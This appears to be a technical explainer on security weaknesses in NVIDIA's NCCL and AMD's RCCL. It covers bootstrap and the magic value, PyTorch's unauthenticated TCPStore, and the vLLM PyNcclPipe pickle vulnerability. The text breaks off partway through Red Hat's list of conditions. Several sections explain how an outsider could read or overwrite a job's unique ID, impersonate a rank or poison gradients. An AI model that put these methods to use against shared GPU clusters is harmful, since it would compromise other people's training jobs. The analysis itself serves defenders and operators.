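# Security weaknesses in collective-communication libraries: NCCL, RCCL and distributed deep learning

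## What these libraries do and whom they trust

A collective-communication library is software that moves data between the processors working on one computation and combines the data on the way. In deep learning, those processors are mostly GPUs, chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. The library usually comes from the chip's maker. NVIDIA provides NCCL (NVIDIA Collective Communications Library), and AMD provides RCCL (ROCm Communication Collectives Library). Large neural networks need many GPUs, for both memory and speed, and GPUs working on the same model constantly exchange results. According to *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026), a typical training iteration, which processes one batch of data and updates the model once, involves hundreds of calls to the library.

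NVIDIA and AMD built these libraries for fast communication among mutually trusted processes in a single job. By default, neither library encrypts its traffic or requires cryptographic proof of a peer's identity. That may do no harm on a cluster used by one team, but on a cluster shared by many customers, much of the security depends on the network and the operating system.

### Four GPUs adding up their gradients

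Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, a little at a time. For each batch of data, a GPU computes a gradient, which has one number per parameter giving the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error. To train faster, engineers put a copy of the model on each of several GPUs and feed each copy different data. Each GPU then computes a different gradient, so the GPUs have to add the gradients together before updating their copies, or the copies will no longer match.

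Take four GPUs and a toy model with four parameters.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient on rank 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient on rank 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient on rank 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient on rank 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum, afterwards on every rank | 11 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

A rank is one numbered member of the group, normally one process driving one GPU, and the numbers run from 0 to n−1. The library's object for the group is the communicator. It is fixed once the ranks have formed it, and a GPU may belong to several, say one for adding gradients and another for splitting up a layer too big for a single chip. Adding the gradients is a collective operation, meaning that every rank in the communicator has to take part. This one is an all-reduce: it combines one array from each rank and gives the result to all of them. In NVIDIA's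 *Collective Operations*, a page of the NCCL user guide, the definition for a sum over k ranks is

out[i] = in0[i] + in1[i] + … + in(k−1)[i]

for every position i in the array.

One common method passes the data round a ring. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen et al., 2025) traces it step by step for NCCL version 2.19.1. Each rank cuts its array into segments and sends only to the next rank in the ring. In the paper's example, four ranks each hold four segments of one number. For parameter 1, rank 0 sends its 1 to rank 1, which adds 3 and sends 4 to rank 2. Rank 2 adds 5 and sends 9 to rank 3. Rank 3 adds 2, stores the total of 11 and sends it to rank 0. Copies then go from rank 0 to rank 1 and from rank 1 to rank 2. The other three parameters travel round at the same time from different starting points. A full loop takes 2k−1 steps for k GPUs, or seven for four GPUs.

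Rank 2 ends up with 11 and no record of how that sum was computed. If rank 1 had added 300 instead of 3, all four GPUs would hold 308, and the arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

Other collective operations follow the same pattern. A broadcast copies one rank's array to all the others. An all-gather collects a piece from each rank and gives every rank the full set, while a reduce-scatter adds the ranks' arrays together and leaves each rank with one piece of the total. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* describes one common training scheme in which every layer of the model produces a reduce-scatter of gradients followed by an all-gather of updated parameters. The traffic therefore includes the model's parameters, so someone who can read enough of it may be able to copy the model, and someone who can change it may be able to alter what the model learns.

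### Between the framework and the network

Most programmers use NCCL only indirectly, through a framework such as PyTorch, which is a toolkit for building and training neural networks, or an engine such as vLLM, which serves a finished model to its users. *NCCLbpf* (2026) lists Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and PyTorch FSDP, which all spread training over many GPUs, among the systems that depend on NCCL. The library runs inside the framework's process and has the same access to files, memory and the network. It runs on top of the vendor's GPU runtime and driver (CUDA for NVIDIA, HIP for AMD) and the network cards. The GPUs do the additions, threads on the main processor start the work and manage connections, and the network cards carry data to other machines.

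The path between two ranks is the transport. Hu and colleagues describe several, of which four matter for security:

- With direct GPU access, one GPU reads or writes another's memory over a link such as NVIDIA's NVLink, without a stop in the main processor's memory.
- With shared host memory, one process writes into a segment of the machine's ordinary memory and another process reads it from there.
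- With TCP sockets, the sender copies data from the GPU into ordinary memory and sends it over a standard network connection, and the receiver copies it back to its own GPU.
- With RDMA, short for remote direct memory access, a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without that machine's processor.

The library chooses among these transports according to the hardware it finds, and a job on several machines often uses more than one at once. They need different protections, because a firewall has no effect on shared host memory and file permissions have no effect on a TCP connection.

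RCCL closely resembles NCCL because AMD started from NVIDIA's code. AMD's *License* for the library carries an NVIDIA copyright for 2015 to 2020 and lists AMD's modifications from 2019 onwards. The project's introductory page, *ROCm Communication Collectives Library*, also lists NVIDIA as the copyright holder for the source code and AMD as the holder for the modifications. RCCL's functions still begin with "nccl", and the instructions in AMD's *Creating a Communicator* assign a rank to each "CUDA device", NVIDIA's name for its own hardware. According to AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide*, the two libraries' operations match well enough in name and meaning that code written for PyTorch's distributed package largely carries over.

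AMD also keeps RCCL up to date with NVIDIA's later NCCL releases. AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.2.0 release notes* (November 2026) list RCCL 2.32.3 as compatible with NCCL 2.32.3. However, AMD adds routines for its own chips, leaves out some of NVIDIA's newer features and sets a few defaults differently. A flaw in NCCL's setup code is therefore a good reason to inspect the corresponding code in RCCL, but it doesn't show that RCCL has the same flaw.

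Gloo, oneCCL and MPI (Message Passing Interface) do comparable work. Gloo, developed by Meta, mostly handles data in CPU memory, and oneCCL is Intel's library. MPI is an older standard from scientific computing with several implementations. NVIDIA compares NCCL with MPI when explaining what NCCL does not do itself.

### A secure network, supplied by the user

NVIDIA's *Setup*, the installation page of the NCCL user guide, states that NCCL does not encrypt network communication by default, so ensuring that it runs over a secure network is "the responsibility of the user". This applies to both the high-speed exchange of data and the bootstrap, the setup phase in which ranks find one another over TCP. An optional build can encrypt NCCL's own TCP sockets with TLS, the protocol that secures web pages, and RCCL now has the same option, but neither covers RDMA or direct GPU access.

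Unlike an MPI environment, NCCL has no launcher to start and manage a job's processes. The application must start them and give each one the unique ID, the data structure that ranks use to find one another. NVIDIA makes the application responsible for protecting both steps, even with TLS switched on. If the application gives the unique ID to the wrong process, NCCL has no independent list of members to check that process against.

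This division of labour is fair in principle, but "the user" may be a researcher who rents GPUs by the hour and has never seen the switch configuration, and the operator who configured the switches may never have read NCCL's setup page. NVIDIA also does not explain in that passage what makes a network secure, so one reader might accept a private address range while another might want a separate physical network for each customer.

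### Who could take advantage

Four kinds of attacker could exploit these assumptions, and they differ mainly in what they can already reach.

An outsider has no account on the job's machines but can reach the job's network, for example from a compromised laptop on an office network that connects to the cluster, or from a virtual machine on the same cloud subnet. The outsider can try to connect to any TCP port the job opens and, from a suitable position on the network, read or change unencrypted traffic. NVIDIA's condition is meant to guard against outsiders, and an operator who actually isolates the network has dealt with most of the problem.

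A co-tenant is a legitimate user running another job on the same machine, GPU interconnect or network, so isolating the cluster from the outside world doesn't protect against one. The operating system and containers have to protect jobs on the same machine from each other, and containers do this by giving each job its own view of the machine. In AMD's *RCCL Documentation* (2026), the example command for starting RCCL in a Docker container weakens this protection. It makes the container share the host's network and inter-process communication, including shared memory, and turns off the system-call filter. This is harmless for a benchmark on a machine with one user, but if two customers each used the command on the same machine, they would remove much of the isolation between them.

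An attacker who controls a process's environment or files needs no network access. In the index of its user guide, NVIDIA lists more than a hundred environment variables for NCCL, and several of them name a configuration file, a hardware description or a plugin to load. *NCCLbpf* points out that plugins run as native code inside the process, without a sandbox. The main concern is an attacker with only partial control, who can, for example, edit a shared job template or write to a directory on the cluster's file system that is open to too many people. Someone who can set any variable for a process can usually take it over by other means.

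The last kind of attacker is a rank inside the job. It may be a real process running compromised code, or it may belong to one of several organisations that are training a model together without fully trusting one another. This rank has the unique ID and, if the job uses one, the pre-shared key. Encryption gives no protection because the hostile rank is a legitimate end of the connection, so the 300 in the toy example would arrive intact and properly encrypted.

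An outsider can also become a rank if the library accepts their connection in place of a missing process.

### Attacks and accidents

Much of what an attacker could do on purpose can also happen by mistake. Suppose a job crashes and the scheduler restarts it, but one process from the old run survives and keeps trying to reach its former peers. If the new run listens at the same address and accepts the connection, the old process joins a job it doesn't belong to. An attacker would look for the same weakness, which is that a process can get in by connecting to the right address and using the right protocol.

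Every rank in a communicator must call a collective operation with the same count and data type. NVIDIA warns that a mismatch leads to undefined behaviour, including hangs, crashes and data corruption. A programming mistake is enough to cause such a mismatch. An all-gather also orders its output by rank, so a process with the wrong rank number puts correct data in the wrong place.

Some of these faults leave no error message. In its November 2026 notes, AMD reports fixing one in RCCL that occurred when the variable NCCL_LSA_TEAM_SIZE was set below the number of ranks on the machine. All-gather and three other operations could then return incorrect data, with parts of the output left unwritten. A typo in a launch script would have had that effect, as would a deliberate edit by someone who controlled the environment. A wrong result is weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary bugs can also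 cause one. The same release fixes a bug that, without any misuse, halved averages of 8-bit numbers on some AMD GPUs.

A leftover process and an attacker require different defenses. Giving each run a random number and refusing connections that present a different one is enough to keep out the leftover process, because two runs will almost never draw the same number. An attacker who has read the number off an unencrypted connection can pass that check. Keeping the attacker out requires a secret that never crosses the network unencrypted.

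## How ranks find one another and form a communicator

A newly started process gets its rank number and the group size from the application, but it has no address for any other rank. Bootstrap supplies those addresses, moving little data and normally taking seconds. Every later connection in the job depends on what the ranks accept during bootstrap.

The steps have stayed in much the same order over the years, but the checks have changed a good deal. *NCCL 源码解析②* (KIDGINBROOK, 2023) goes through an early version of the code without giving its number. *关于nano banana模型实践的思考*, a Chinese walk-through of NCCL despite its title about an image model, shows more recent code.

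### Creating the unique ID

The application picks one process, usually rank 0, to call ncclGetUniqueId. main-horse's *Initialization and Generation of ncclUniqueId*, a translated commentary on early NCCL code, describes what the call does. The function lists the machine's network interfaces, takes the IP address of the first usable one and opens a listening TCP socket on it, at a free port assigned by the operating system. It then starts a thread, called the root listener, to accept the ranks' first connections. Finally, it copies the address and port into the unique ID, which contained nothing else in early NCCL.

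Despite its name, the early ID contained only the address and port to connect to. Anyone who knew the machine's address needed to find only the port, out of 65,535 possible TCP ports.

The listener uses one network interface, so the choice of interface also determines which network can reach it. According to NVIDIA's *Environment Variables*, NCCL by default skips the loopback interface, which only connects a machine to itself, and Docker's virtual interfaces, unless it finds nothing else. It prefers interfaces whose names start with "ib", the usual prefix for InfiniBand cards. These rules are designed to provide a fast, working connection and don't depend on who else is on the network. If a machine is connected to an office network and a private GPU network, both through ordinary Ethernet cards, the defaults may well put the listener on the office network.

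An administrator can choose which network interfaces NCCL uses by setting NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME, though its matching rules are easy to get wrong. A plain value is treated as a prefix, so "eth1" also selects eth10 and eth11. A leading equals sign requires an exact match, and a leading caret excludes matching interfaces. Setting the variable also bypasses automatic selection, so NCCL may use every interface that matches.

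It is hard to write firewall rules for randomly assigned ports. NVIDIA's *Networking Troubleshooting* suggests narrowing the range from which Linux assigns them, for example to 50000–51000, so that an administrator can write a rule for those ports alone. This helps against outsiders, but it also makes a new job much more likely to receive a port that a recently ended job used, because Linux then chooses from only about a thousand ports instead of the usual 28,000 or so.

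Next, the application sends the ID to the other processes. NVIDIA's example program broadcasts it over MPI, while PyTorch passes it through TCPStore, a key-value service on the network.

### Reporting to the root listener

Every rank, including rank 0, now calls ncclCommInitRank with the ID, its own number and the group size. In the code that KIDGINBROOK quotes, each rank first opens two listening sockets, one for a neighbouring rank and one for the root. It then connects to the address in the ID and sends its rank number, the group size and the addresses of both sockets.

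With thousands of ranks, these connections could overwhelm the listener, so NCCL spreads them out. In the early code, each rank in a group of more than 128 waited as many milliseconds as its rank number, so the last of 10,000 ranks waited ten seconds. Since version 2.23, NVIDIA has used a default threshold of 256 ranks and a target rate of 7,000 messages a second, which cuts that wait to about 1.4 seconds.

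The early root listener took the group size from the first record to arrive. If a later record gave a different size or repeated a rank number, the listener logged a warning and stopped. These checks help catch launch errors, such as a script that starts two processes as rank 2.

The listener accepted everything else in the record without proof. It did not compare the addresses in a record with the address the connection came from, and it could not tell whether the sender of rank 2's record was the process that the application had started as rank 2.

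Suppose a job has four ranks, rank 2 is slow to start, and a process from outside the job reports as rank 2 first. That process may belong to an attacker or just be left over from an earlier run. If the real rank 2 reports while the listener is still waiting for rank 3, the listener detects the duplicate and stops, so the job fails. If ranks 0, 1 and 3 have already reported, the outside process's record completes the set. The listener then stops accepting connections, the real rank 2 cannot connect, and the other three ranks continue with the outside process. The loop that collected the records also had no time limit, so an outside process could take a missing rank's place for as long as that rank stayed missing.

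The checks made the early bootstrap easy to disrupt, because a single stray record with the wrong group size ended it for every rank. If the stray record arrived first, later records were compared against its wrong size, so the first genuine rank to report caused a mismatch.

### Linking the ranks in a ring

Once the root has received every rank's record, it connects back to each rank and sends it the address of the next one. Rank 0 receives rank 1's address, rank 1 receives rank 2's, and so on until rank 3 receives rank 0's. Each rank then connects to its successor and accepts a connection from its predecessor, forming a ring without further help from the root.

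In the early code, a rank treated the first connection on one of its sockets as the root and the first connection on the other as its predecessor, and did not verify the identity of either. A wrong process could therefore enter at this stage too, without contacting the root listener, if it connected to one of those sockets before the proper peer did.

The ranks then pass their addresses around the ring until every rank has the full list. The early version took n−1 steps, which is three steps for four ranks. Newer code sends in both directions at once, and the log in *关于nano banana模型实践的思考* shows four ranks finishing in two steps.

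The newer code also opens more sockets. One belongs to the proxy, a helper thread that registers GPU memory and manages connections at the request of other ranks. Another lets any two ranks exchange messages directly, and a local socket serves ranks on the same machine. In the log, rank 0 opens four TCP listening sockets during bootstrap, so a server with eight ranks would open 32. Protecting only the root listener would leave most of the job's open ports unprotected.

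After exchanging addresses, the ranks exchange longer descriptions of themselves, which include the NCCL version, the GPU's position on the machine's internal bus, its memory size and a number identifying the machine. NCCL then checks that all the ranks run the same version and that no two use the same GPU, which it detects by comparing machine numbers and bus positions. (An experimental setting has allowed shared GPUs since version 2.30.) These checks will catch a bad installation or a launch script that assigns one GPU twice, but each rank supplies its own description, so a process can pass them by reporting false values.

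A single root listener becomes a bottleneck as the group grows, because every rank has to contact it. In NCCL 2.23, NVIDIA added a function that accepts several unique IDs and divides the ranks among their listeners. Several processes must each create an ID, and the application has to collect the IDs and distribute the whole set. This creates more listeners and more IDs to protect.

The same release added an option, NCCL_OOB_NET_ENABLE, that moves part of the bootstrap traffic onto the fast network used for data. NVIDIA leaves it off by default because NCCL would be using those network cards before examining the hardware, and might pick a misconfigured one. When the option is on, firewall rules or encryption written for TCP sockets may no longer cover that traffic.

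### From an address to a magic value

Later versions of NCCL add a 64-bit number, called the magic value, to the unique ID. A process that connects to an NCCL socket must send the right value before the other side will accept the connection. As *关于nano banana模型实践的思考* explains, the root listener accepts a rank only if it sends the value in the ID. Ranks require the root's value when the root connects back to them, and the communicator's value on the ring, proxy and direct-message sockets.

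This stops anyone without the number from exploiting the gaps described above. A stray record no longer reaches the group-size check, and a process can't impersonate the root or a neighbour just by connecting first. The checks on the record's contents still matter for catching mistakes by the job's own processes, which all have the number.

NVIDIA probably added the magic value to NCCL in version 2.16.2, dated 30 November 2022. Its release notes, mirrored in GitLink's *Commit Graph*, describe that version's socket code as "more robust and protected" but do not mention a magic value. The notes for version 2.27.3, dated 29 May 2025, do mention it, in an entry about what happens when reading it fails. The "magic number" in the notes for 2.21.5 is a different marker, placed around the communicator object in memory to help NCCL detect corruption. The code in KIDGINBROOK's April 2023 article has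 no magic value, but the article may describe an older release.

The evidence therefore supports 2.16.2 as a likely starting point and 2.27.3 as a safe upper limit. An operator running a version between them can check its source code.

### Addresses fixed in advance

An administrator can avoid distributing an ID by setting the variable NCCL_COMM_ID to an address and port, from which every process then builds the ID. This helps when a launch script can set environment variables but cannot easily pass data between processes. It also makes the connection point predictable, since processes in every run that uses the same script will connect at the same address and port.

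After a job ends, the operating system may keep its port unavailable to new processes for a while, which is a problem when the next job needs that same predictable port. The early NCCL code that main-horse reproduces therefore enables address and port reuse whenever the environment sets the port, with a comment that this is to make sure NCCL gets it. This is risky because Linux can then let two processes listen on the same port at the same time and divide new connections between them. Two jobs started from one template could each receive some of the other's ranks.

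Linux only allows this port sharing between processes of the same user, which keeps out an ordinary co-tenant. This protection is weaker between containers, because Docker containers often run as root and Linux treats them as the same user unless the operator has given them separate user identities. If they also share the host's network, as in AMD's example command for RCCL, two customers' containers could share a port.

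The magic value is less useful with NCCL_COMM_ID than with an ordinary unique ID. According to AMD's *Environment Variables*, communicators formed through NCCL_COMM_ID have a separate magic value from the one used by the transports. But the variable holds only an address and a port, so it has no room for a random number, and every process has to arrive at the same value without receiving it. NVIDIA's published source code uses a constant built into the library. Two jobs at the same fixed address would therefore present the same value, as would a process left over from an earlier run. On a shared cluster it is better to let NCCL generate the ID, or at least to give every run a different port.

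### How much protection 64 bits give

A 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 1.84 × 10¹⁹. Someone guessing without repeating a guess will on average have to try half of them. At a million guesses a second, that takes

2⁶³ ÷ 10⁶ ≈ 9.22 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 292,000 years.

A million guesses a second is a high estimate, since each guess needs its own TCP connection and the listener would struggle to handle that many. Bootstrap is also short. If a root listener stays open for a minute, the attacker gets 60 million guesses and has roughly a one in 307 billion chance of guessing the value. This calculation assumes the value is random, so it does not apply to the constant used with NCCL_COMM_ID.

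An accidental match is rarer still: the chance that two given communicators drew the same value is one in 1.84 × 10¹⁹.

However, an attacker can obtain the magic value without guessing it. The unique ID contains it, and in a default build every connection begins by sending it unencrypted. Capturing one handshake is enough, because the communicator's other sockets check for the same value.

All the ranks in a communicator also share the value, so presenting it proves that a process has the value but not which rank the process is. Anyone who has read it can report as rank 2 or rank 3, and the root listener can then check only for duplicates and a matching group size.

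A random magic value keeps out leftover processes, port scanners, other users' jobs, and outsiders who can connect but can't read the traffic. It does not stop a hostile rank or anyone who can read the traffic or the ID, and it does not protect data sent after the handshake.

### A different value for the transports

After bootstrap creates the communicator, the ranks may have to open more TCP connections before they can move data. The socket transport sends all its data over TCP, and even RDMA connections begin with a short TCP exchange in which the two sides set up the connection between their network cards. These sockets have their own magic value, which defaults to a constant built into the library.

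Checking for a constant can keep out a program that isn't NCCL, but it can't distinguish one NCCL job from another because both send the same number. If a process from job A connects to a port that now belongs to job B, it passes the check.

The variable NCCL_SOCKET_MAGIC, which both AMD and NVIDIA document, replaces the constant. AMD recommends setting it to the same value on every process of a job, such as the job number from the cluster scheduler Slurm, to reduce "accidental cross-talk when unrelated workloads share nodes and ports". The variable does not affect the bootstrap sockets, so it does not remove the weakness of a fixed NCCL_COMM_ID.

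A job number is a sensible choice for preventing accidents. The scheduler gives each running job a different number, and every process can read its own job's number from the environment, so nobody has to distribute it. However, if a user starts two training runs inside the same Slurm job, both get the same number and the check can't tell them apart.

A job number offers almost no protection against an attacker. Slurm assigns the numbers in sequence, and on many clusters any user can list the running jobs with their numbers. Even without the list, if a cluster has run fewer than ten million jobs, the 64-bit value is mostly zeros and there are fewer than ten million candidates. An attacker could try them all in ten seconds at the rate used above.

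A new random 64-bit number for each job would make guessing impractical again, though the handshake would still expose the number to anyone reading the network. If NCCL can't parse the configured value, for example because of a typo, it logs a warning and falls back to the built-in constant. If this happens in every process, the job runs normally but without the separation the administrator wanted. If it happens in only some processes, they can't connect to the rest because their values differ.

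AMD says cross-talk can happen but cites no cases. How often it has mixed up real jobs is unknown, and it would hardly ever happen on a cluster that gives each job whole machines and its own network.

### Documented failures and their causes

Most recorded bootstrap problems are ordinary failures rather than attacks. A job hangs or stops with an error, and the user has to work out why. NVIDIA confirms in general terms that the choice of network interface can be a cause. NCCL may select an interface that is switched on but can't reach the other machines, and setup then fails or hangs. The user can fix this by naming the right interface in NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME.

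The release notes are the best evidence for specific bugs because their writers had found something to fix. GitLink has the notes for the last three of these releases, and a longer history on the same site covers the first.

| NCCL version | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.19.4 (November 2023) | Large jobs could run out of ports when every rank connected to every other | NCCL connects in rounds, by default with 128 peers per round |
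| 2.21.5 (April 2024) | Reordered packets could cause a mismatch during bootstrap | Two successive exchanges carry different tags |
| 2.24.3 (January 2025) | A socket connection could fail because a host was unreachable | NCCL tries again |
| 2.27.3 (May 2025) | Accepting a connection could fail because reading the magic value failed | NCCL goes back to accepting connections |

The 2.21.5 bug shows that ranks can confuse messages even when they all belong to the same job. While setting up the transports, two ranks exchanged connection details and then sent a second message to confirm that both had reached the same point. Both messages carried the same tag, so a rank could mistake one for the other if they arrived out of order. TCP preserves order within a connection but not between connections. The fix was to give the messages different tags. A magic value would not have helped, because both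 messages came from the right sender.

The 2.27.3 change relates more directly to connections from outside the job. The release note implies that NCCL already went back to waiting after some failed connections, but not when it couldn't read the magic value at all. A program that connects and immediately disconnects, as a port scanner does, could cause that failure. This is only a plausible example, because the note cites a numbered bug report without describing what triggered the bug. The same release corrected the code that searches for an interface on a matching subnet.

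By default, NVIDIA allows 34 retries, waiting 100 milliseconds after the first failure, 200 after the second and so on, for a total of 59.5 seconds. This gives a slow machine about a minute to come up before the retries run out. But a process left over from a dead job can also keep trying an old address for that minute, and if a new job receives that port in the meantime, only the magic value keeps the two jobs separate. The narrow port range suggested for firewalls makes such accidents more likely.

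Users' own reports are harder to interpret. In GitHub's *NCCL2.20.5 meets "Message truncated : received 1024 bytes instead of 256" error*, a user reported that a job failed on version 2.20.5 but not on 2.18.5. An NVIDIA developer replied that the company had fixed "a similar-looking bug" in 2.21 and asked the user to try the latest version. The reordering fix fits well, since a rank expecting a short message would see this error if a longer one arrived first. But the developer said only that the bugs looked alike, and the user guessed instead that 2.20 chose wrong communication paths on some systems.

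In another report, albertz (2023) describes NCCL 2.18.1 failing to connect to an IPv6 address on the network interface ib0, first with the error "Cannot assign requested address" and later with "Software caused connection abort". The address was link-local, so it works only within one network segment and only if the connecting machine also specifies the right interface. NCCL may therefore have chosen the wrong address, but albertz had not established the cause. Version 2.24.3 later fixed some errors with the second message that occurred when NCCL retried a connection. Version 2.18.1 predates those retries, so the fix may be unrelated to this failure.

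Choosing an interface by hand does not always fix the problem either. In *NCCL socket transport fails with pipeline parallelism (mesh_pp) on DGX Spark*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user of NCCL 2.28.9 had specified the same interface on both ranks but still saw repeated timeouts while creating a communicator. The first suggestion was to follow NVIDIA's standard setup guide to find out whether the fault was in the application or at a lower level.

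None of these three reports contains evidence of an attack. But a connection from outside the job and a badly chosen network interface can cause the same hang, so an operator can't identify the cause from the hang alone. The logs are more useful. With NCCL_DEBUG set to INFO, NCCL logs the bootstrap steps by default, and since version 2.27.3 its socket messages include the peer's address where relevant. An address that belongs to none of the job's machines is a reason to look beyond the usual configuration mistakes.

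## How frameworks distribute the unique ID, and what has been disclosed

A random magic value protects a communicator from outsiders only while it stays secret, and every rank receives it as part of the unique ID. NVIDIA lets the application choose how to distribute the ID. PyTorch uses TCPStore, a key-value store accessed over TCP. Anyone who can reach the store can request the ID.

### From rank 0 to the other ranks

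PyTorch calls the step in which processes find one another "rendezvous". According to PyTorch's *Distributed communication package* (2017, last updated June 2026), rendezvous gives each process its rank, the number of processes and access to a shared key-value store. By default, each process reads its rank from the environment variable RANK, the number of processes from WORLD_SIZE, and the address and port of the rank 0 machine from MASTER_ADDR and MASTER_PORT. The store's server normally runs as a background thread in the rank 0 process.

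The code that then passes on the ID is in PyTorch's *ProcessGroupNCCL.cpp*, here in version 2.6.0:

1. Rank 0 calls ncclGetUniqueId, and NCCL starts the root listener.
2. Rank 0 writes the 128-byte ID to the store. The key is a counter, which goes up by one with each new communicator.
3. The other ranks ask the store for the same key and wait until it exists.
4. Each of them checks that the value has the right length, copies it and joins the communicator.

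The length check catches a truncated value but not a wrong ID of the right length. The ID is not signed, so ranks 1 to 3 use whatever value is stored under the key without checking that it came from rank 0.

A job can write several IDs to the store because it may need several communicators. Two ranks that exchange data only with each other get their own communicator, and its ID is stored under a key made from their two rank numbers. PyTorch normally doesn't create a communicator until the first operation, so new IDs may appear in the store well after the job has started. PyTorch builds for AMD GPUs run the same code with RCCL in place of NCCL, and everything said here about the store applies to them too.

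### What a client of the store can do

The store checks each client only once, when it connects. The client must first send a 32-bit validation number, and the server drops the connection if the number is wrong. The number is a constant in PyTorch's *TCPStoreBackend.hpp*, so it is the same for every job and anyone can read it in the source. The check keeps out port scanners and programs that connect by mistake.

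Once a client passes that check, PyTorch's *TCPStoreBackend.cpp*, the older of two server implementations, lets it read, set, append to or delete any key. Keys have no owners, and none are read-only. The default is now a newer implementation built on the networking library libuv, but PyTorch's security policy makes no exception for it.

Read access to the store is enough to defeat the magic value, because a client can get the value with one request instead of guessing it. To take a missing rank's place, an outsider must still report to the root listener before the real rank does. But the store lets any client wait for a key, so the outsider can get the ID as early as the ranks do. The function that shares the ID doesn't delete it afterwards, so it can stay in the store for as long as the store runs, and the communicator's other sockets accept the same magic value.

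Overwriting the ID does more damage. If an outsider replaces it before ranks 1 to 3 have read it, those ranks connect to a root listener the outsider chose, which determines each rank's neighbours. An outside process could then stand in for rank 0. In the toy job with four GPUs, ranks 1 to 3 contribute 3, 5 and 2 for the first parameter, and the outsider could replace rank 0's contribution of 1 with any number. The real rank 0 never rereads the ID, so it would wait at its own listener for ranks that never connect. Someone would probably notice the stall, unless the outsider also supplied stand-ins for the missing ranks.

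Deleting the ID before the other ranks have read it stops the job from starting. An older PyTorch change, *Add ability to abort NCCL communicators from the store*, had each rank that aborted a communicator write the communicator's ID to the store. A watchdog thread on each of the other ranks looked for such entries and aborted too. Presumably any client able to write to the store could also have stopped a job this way.

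Two jobs can also collide in the store by accident. Suppose a user starts job B with the same address and port as job A, which is still starting up. Job B's rank 0 can't open the port and fails, but its other ranks connect to job A's store, pass the validation check and request the counter key, which is the same in both jobs. They receive job A's ID and report to job A's root listener. The magic value doesn't keep them out because it is part of the ID they received. This follows from the code, but how often it happens is unknown.

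PyTorch does document a similar accident when processes coordinate through a file on a shared file system instead of TCPStore. Its developers warn that reusing the name of a file left by an earlier run can cause deadlocks and failures, and they make the user responsible for removing the file. The file system's permissions determine who can read or change the ID, so this method is safer than an open port only if the directory is private.

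### The store's address and the store's reach

Setting MASTER_ADDR to a private address does not make the store listen only on that address. The other ranks use MASTER_ADDR to connect to the server, but the server does not use it to choose where to listen. In PyTorch's *socket.cpp*, the function that opens a listening socket takes a port and no address, so the operating system accepts connections on every network interface of the machine.

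NCCL's root listener is less exposed than the store because it uses one interface and a random port. The store's default port is 29500, according to PyTorch's *TCPStore.hpp*, so an outsider looking for PyTorch jobs knows which port to try first. The fixed port also makes it easy for an administrator to write a firewall rule.

A programmer can restrict where the store listens by opening a socket on the right address and passing it to the store. PyTorch's tutorial *TCPStore libuv backend* warns that the newer server it introduces did not support this at the time, so the programmer had to switch back to the older one. Few users are likely to pass in a socket or switch servers unless they know that the store ignores its address when listening.

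### PyTorch's policy

PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as distributed with version 2.6.0, states that the distributed features are for internal communication and "not built for use in untrusted environments or networks". It lists TCPStore among the parts that have no authorization protocol, send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere. It warns that anybody with access to the network can run arbitrary code with the privileges of the user running PyTorch. PyTorch's developers don't count any of the topics in this part of the policy as vulnerabilities in PyTorch.

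The policy's warning about arbitrary code covers all the distributed features, not only TCPStore. A unique ID is only an address and a number, so a false one sends a rank to the wrong place but doesn't run code on it. The risk of running arbitrary code grows when a program passes Python objects through the store or another PyTorch channel. A user who follows the policy will be safe from both misdirected ranks and arbitrary code.

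The developers say they left out authorization for performance reasons. That makes sense for gradients, where encryption would have to keep up with very fast links. It is less convincing for the store, which handles a few short messages from each rank during setup. Checking a pre-shared key once per connection would add very little to a phase that already takes seconds. Launchers already give every process the store's address, so they could distribute the key the same way.

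XGBoost, a library for training decision trees, has a similar limitation to PyTorch. Its *Security disclosure* states that it isn't designed to protect against malicious Python objects sent between its workers, and tells users to make sure that nobody else can control the network.

### CVE-2025-47277: a private address that wasn't

In 2025, this policy and assumptions about TCPStore built into vLLM, a serving engine, together created a critical vulnerability. vLLM can serve a language model across several machines, and one of its experimental features moved the KV cache between them. The KV cache holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so they don't have to be recomputed for each new word. A class called PyNcclPipe sent the cache from GPU to GPU through NCCL and sent control messages, such as a description of the data about to arrive, through the CPU.

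In its advisory GHSA-hjq4-87xh-g4fv, vLLM traces the vulnerability to two causes. First, the control messages were Python objects in the pickle format, and the receiver loaded whatever arrived with Python's standard unpickling function. A pickle can contain instructions to call functions while it loads, so anyone who could send one to the receiver could run code there. Second, the service listened on every network interface, although vLLM's developers meant only machines on a private network to reach it. Operators set the service's private address with the option --kv-ip, but vLLM passed that address to TCPStore, which used it only on the client side. An operator who had followed the instructions could still have the port open to an office network or the internet.

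The flaw's entry in the CVE list of publicly known vulnerabilities, MITRE's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service* (2025), dates from 20 May 2025. It lists versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 as affected, but only when they use PyNcclPipe with vLLM's older V0 engine. The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale, because an attacker needs no account and no help from a user. The same day, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added an assessment that records no known exploitation but notes that attackers could automate it. Three parties found the flaw independently, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) names them as kikayli of Tencent's Zhuque Lab, omjeki and Russell Bryant.

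Version 0.8.5 fixed the exposure by making the store listen only on the configured private address. The advisory describes no change to the way the receiver loads objects, so a compromised machine on the private network or a hostile rank could presumably still send a malicious object.

Somebody also reported the listening behaviour privately to PyTorch, whose developers replied that it was intentional, which is consistent with their policy. But TCPStore takes a host address as its first argument, and a programmer could reasonably expect the server to listen there. vLLM's developers evidently did, although their own security guide warned users to keep this traffic on a secured network. A careful reader of PyTorch's policy would learn that the store needs protection, but not that it ignores its address.

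Red Hat, which sells products that include vLLM, rated the flaw Moderate. In Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025), the company lists four conditions that all have to hold:

- The deployment runs the V0 engine, which was the default only before version 0.8.0.
- It uses PyNcclPipe in an affected version.
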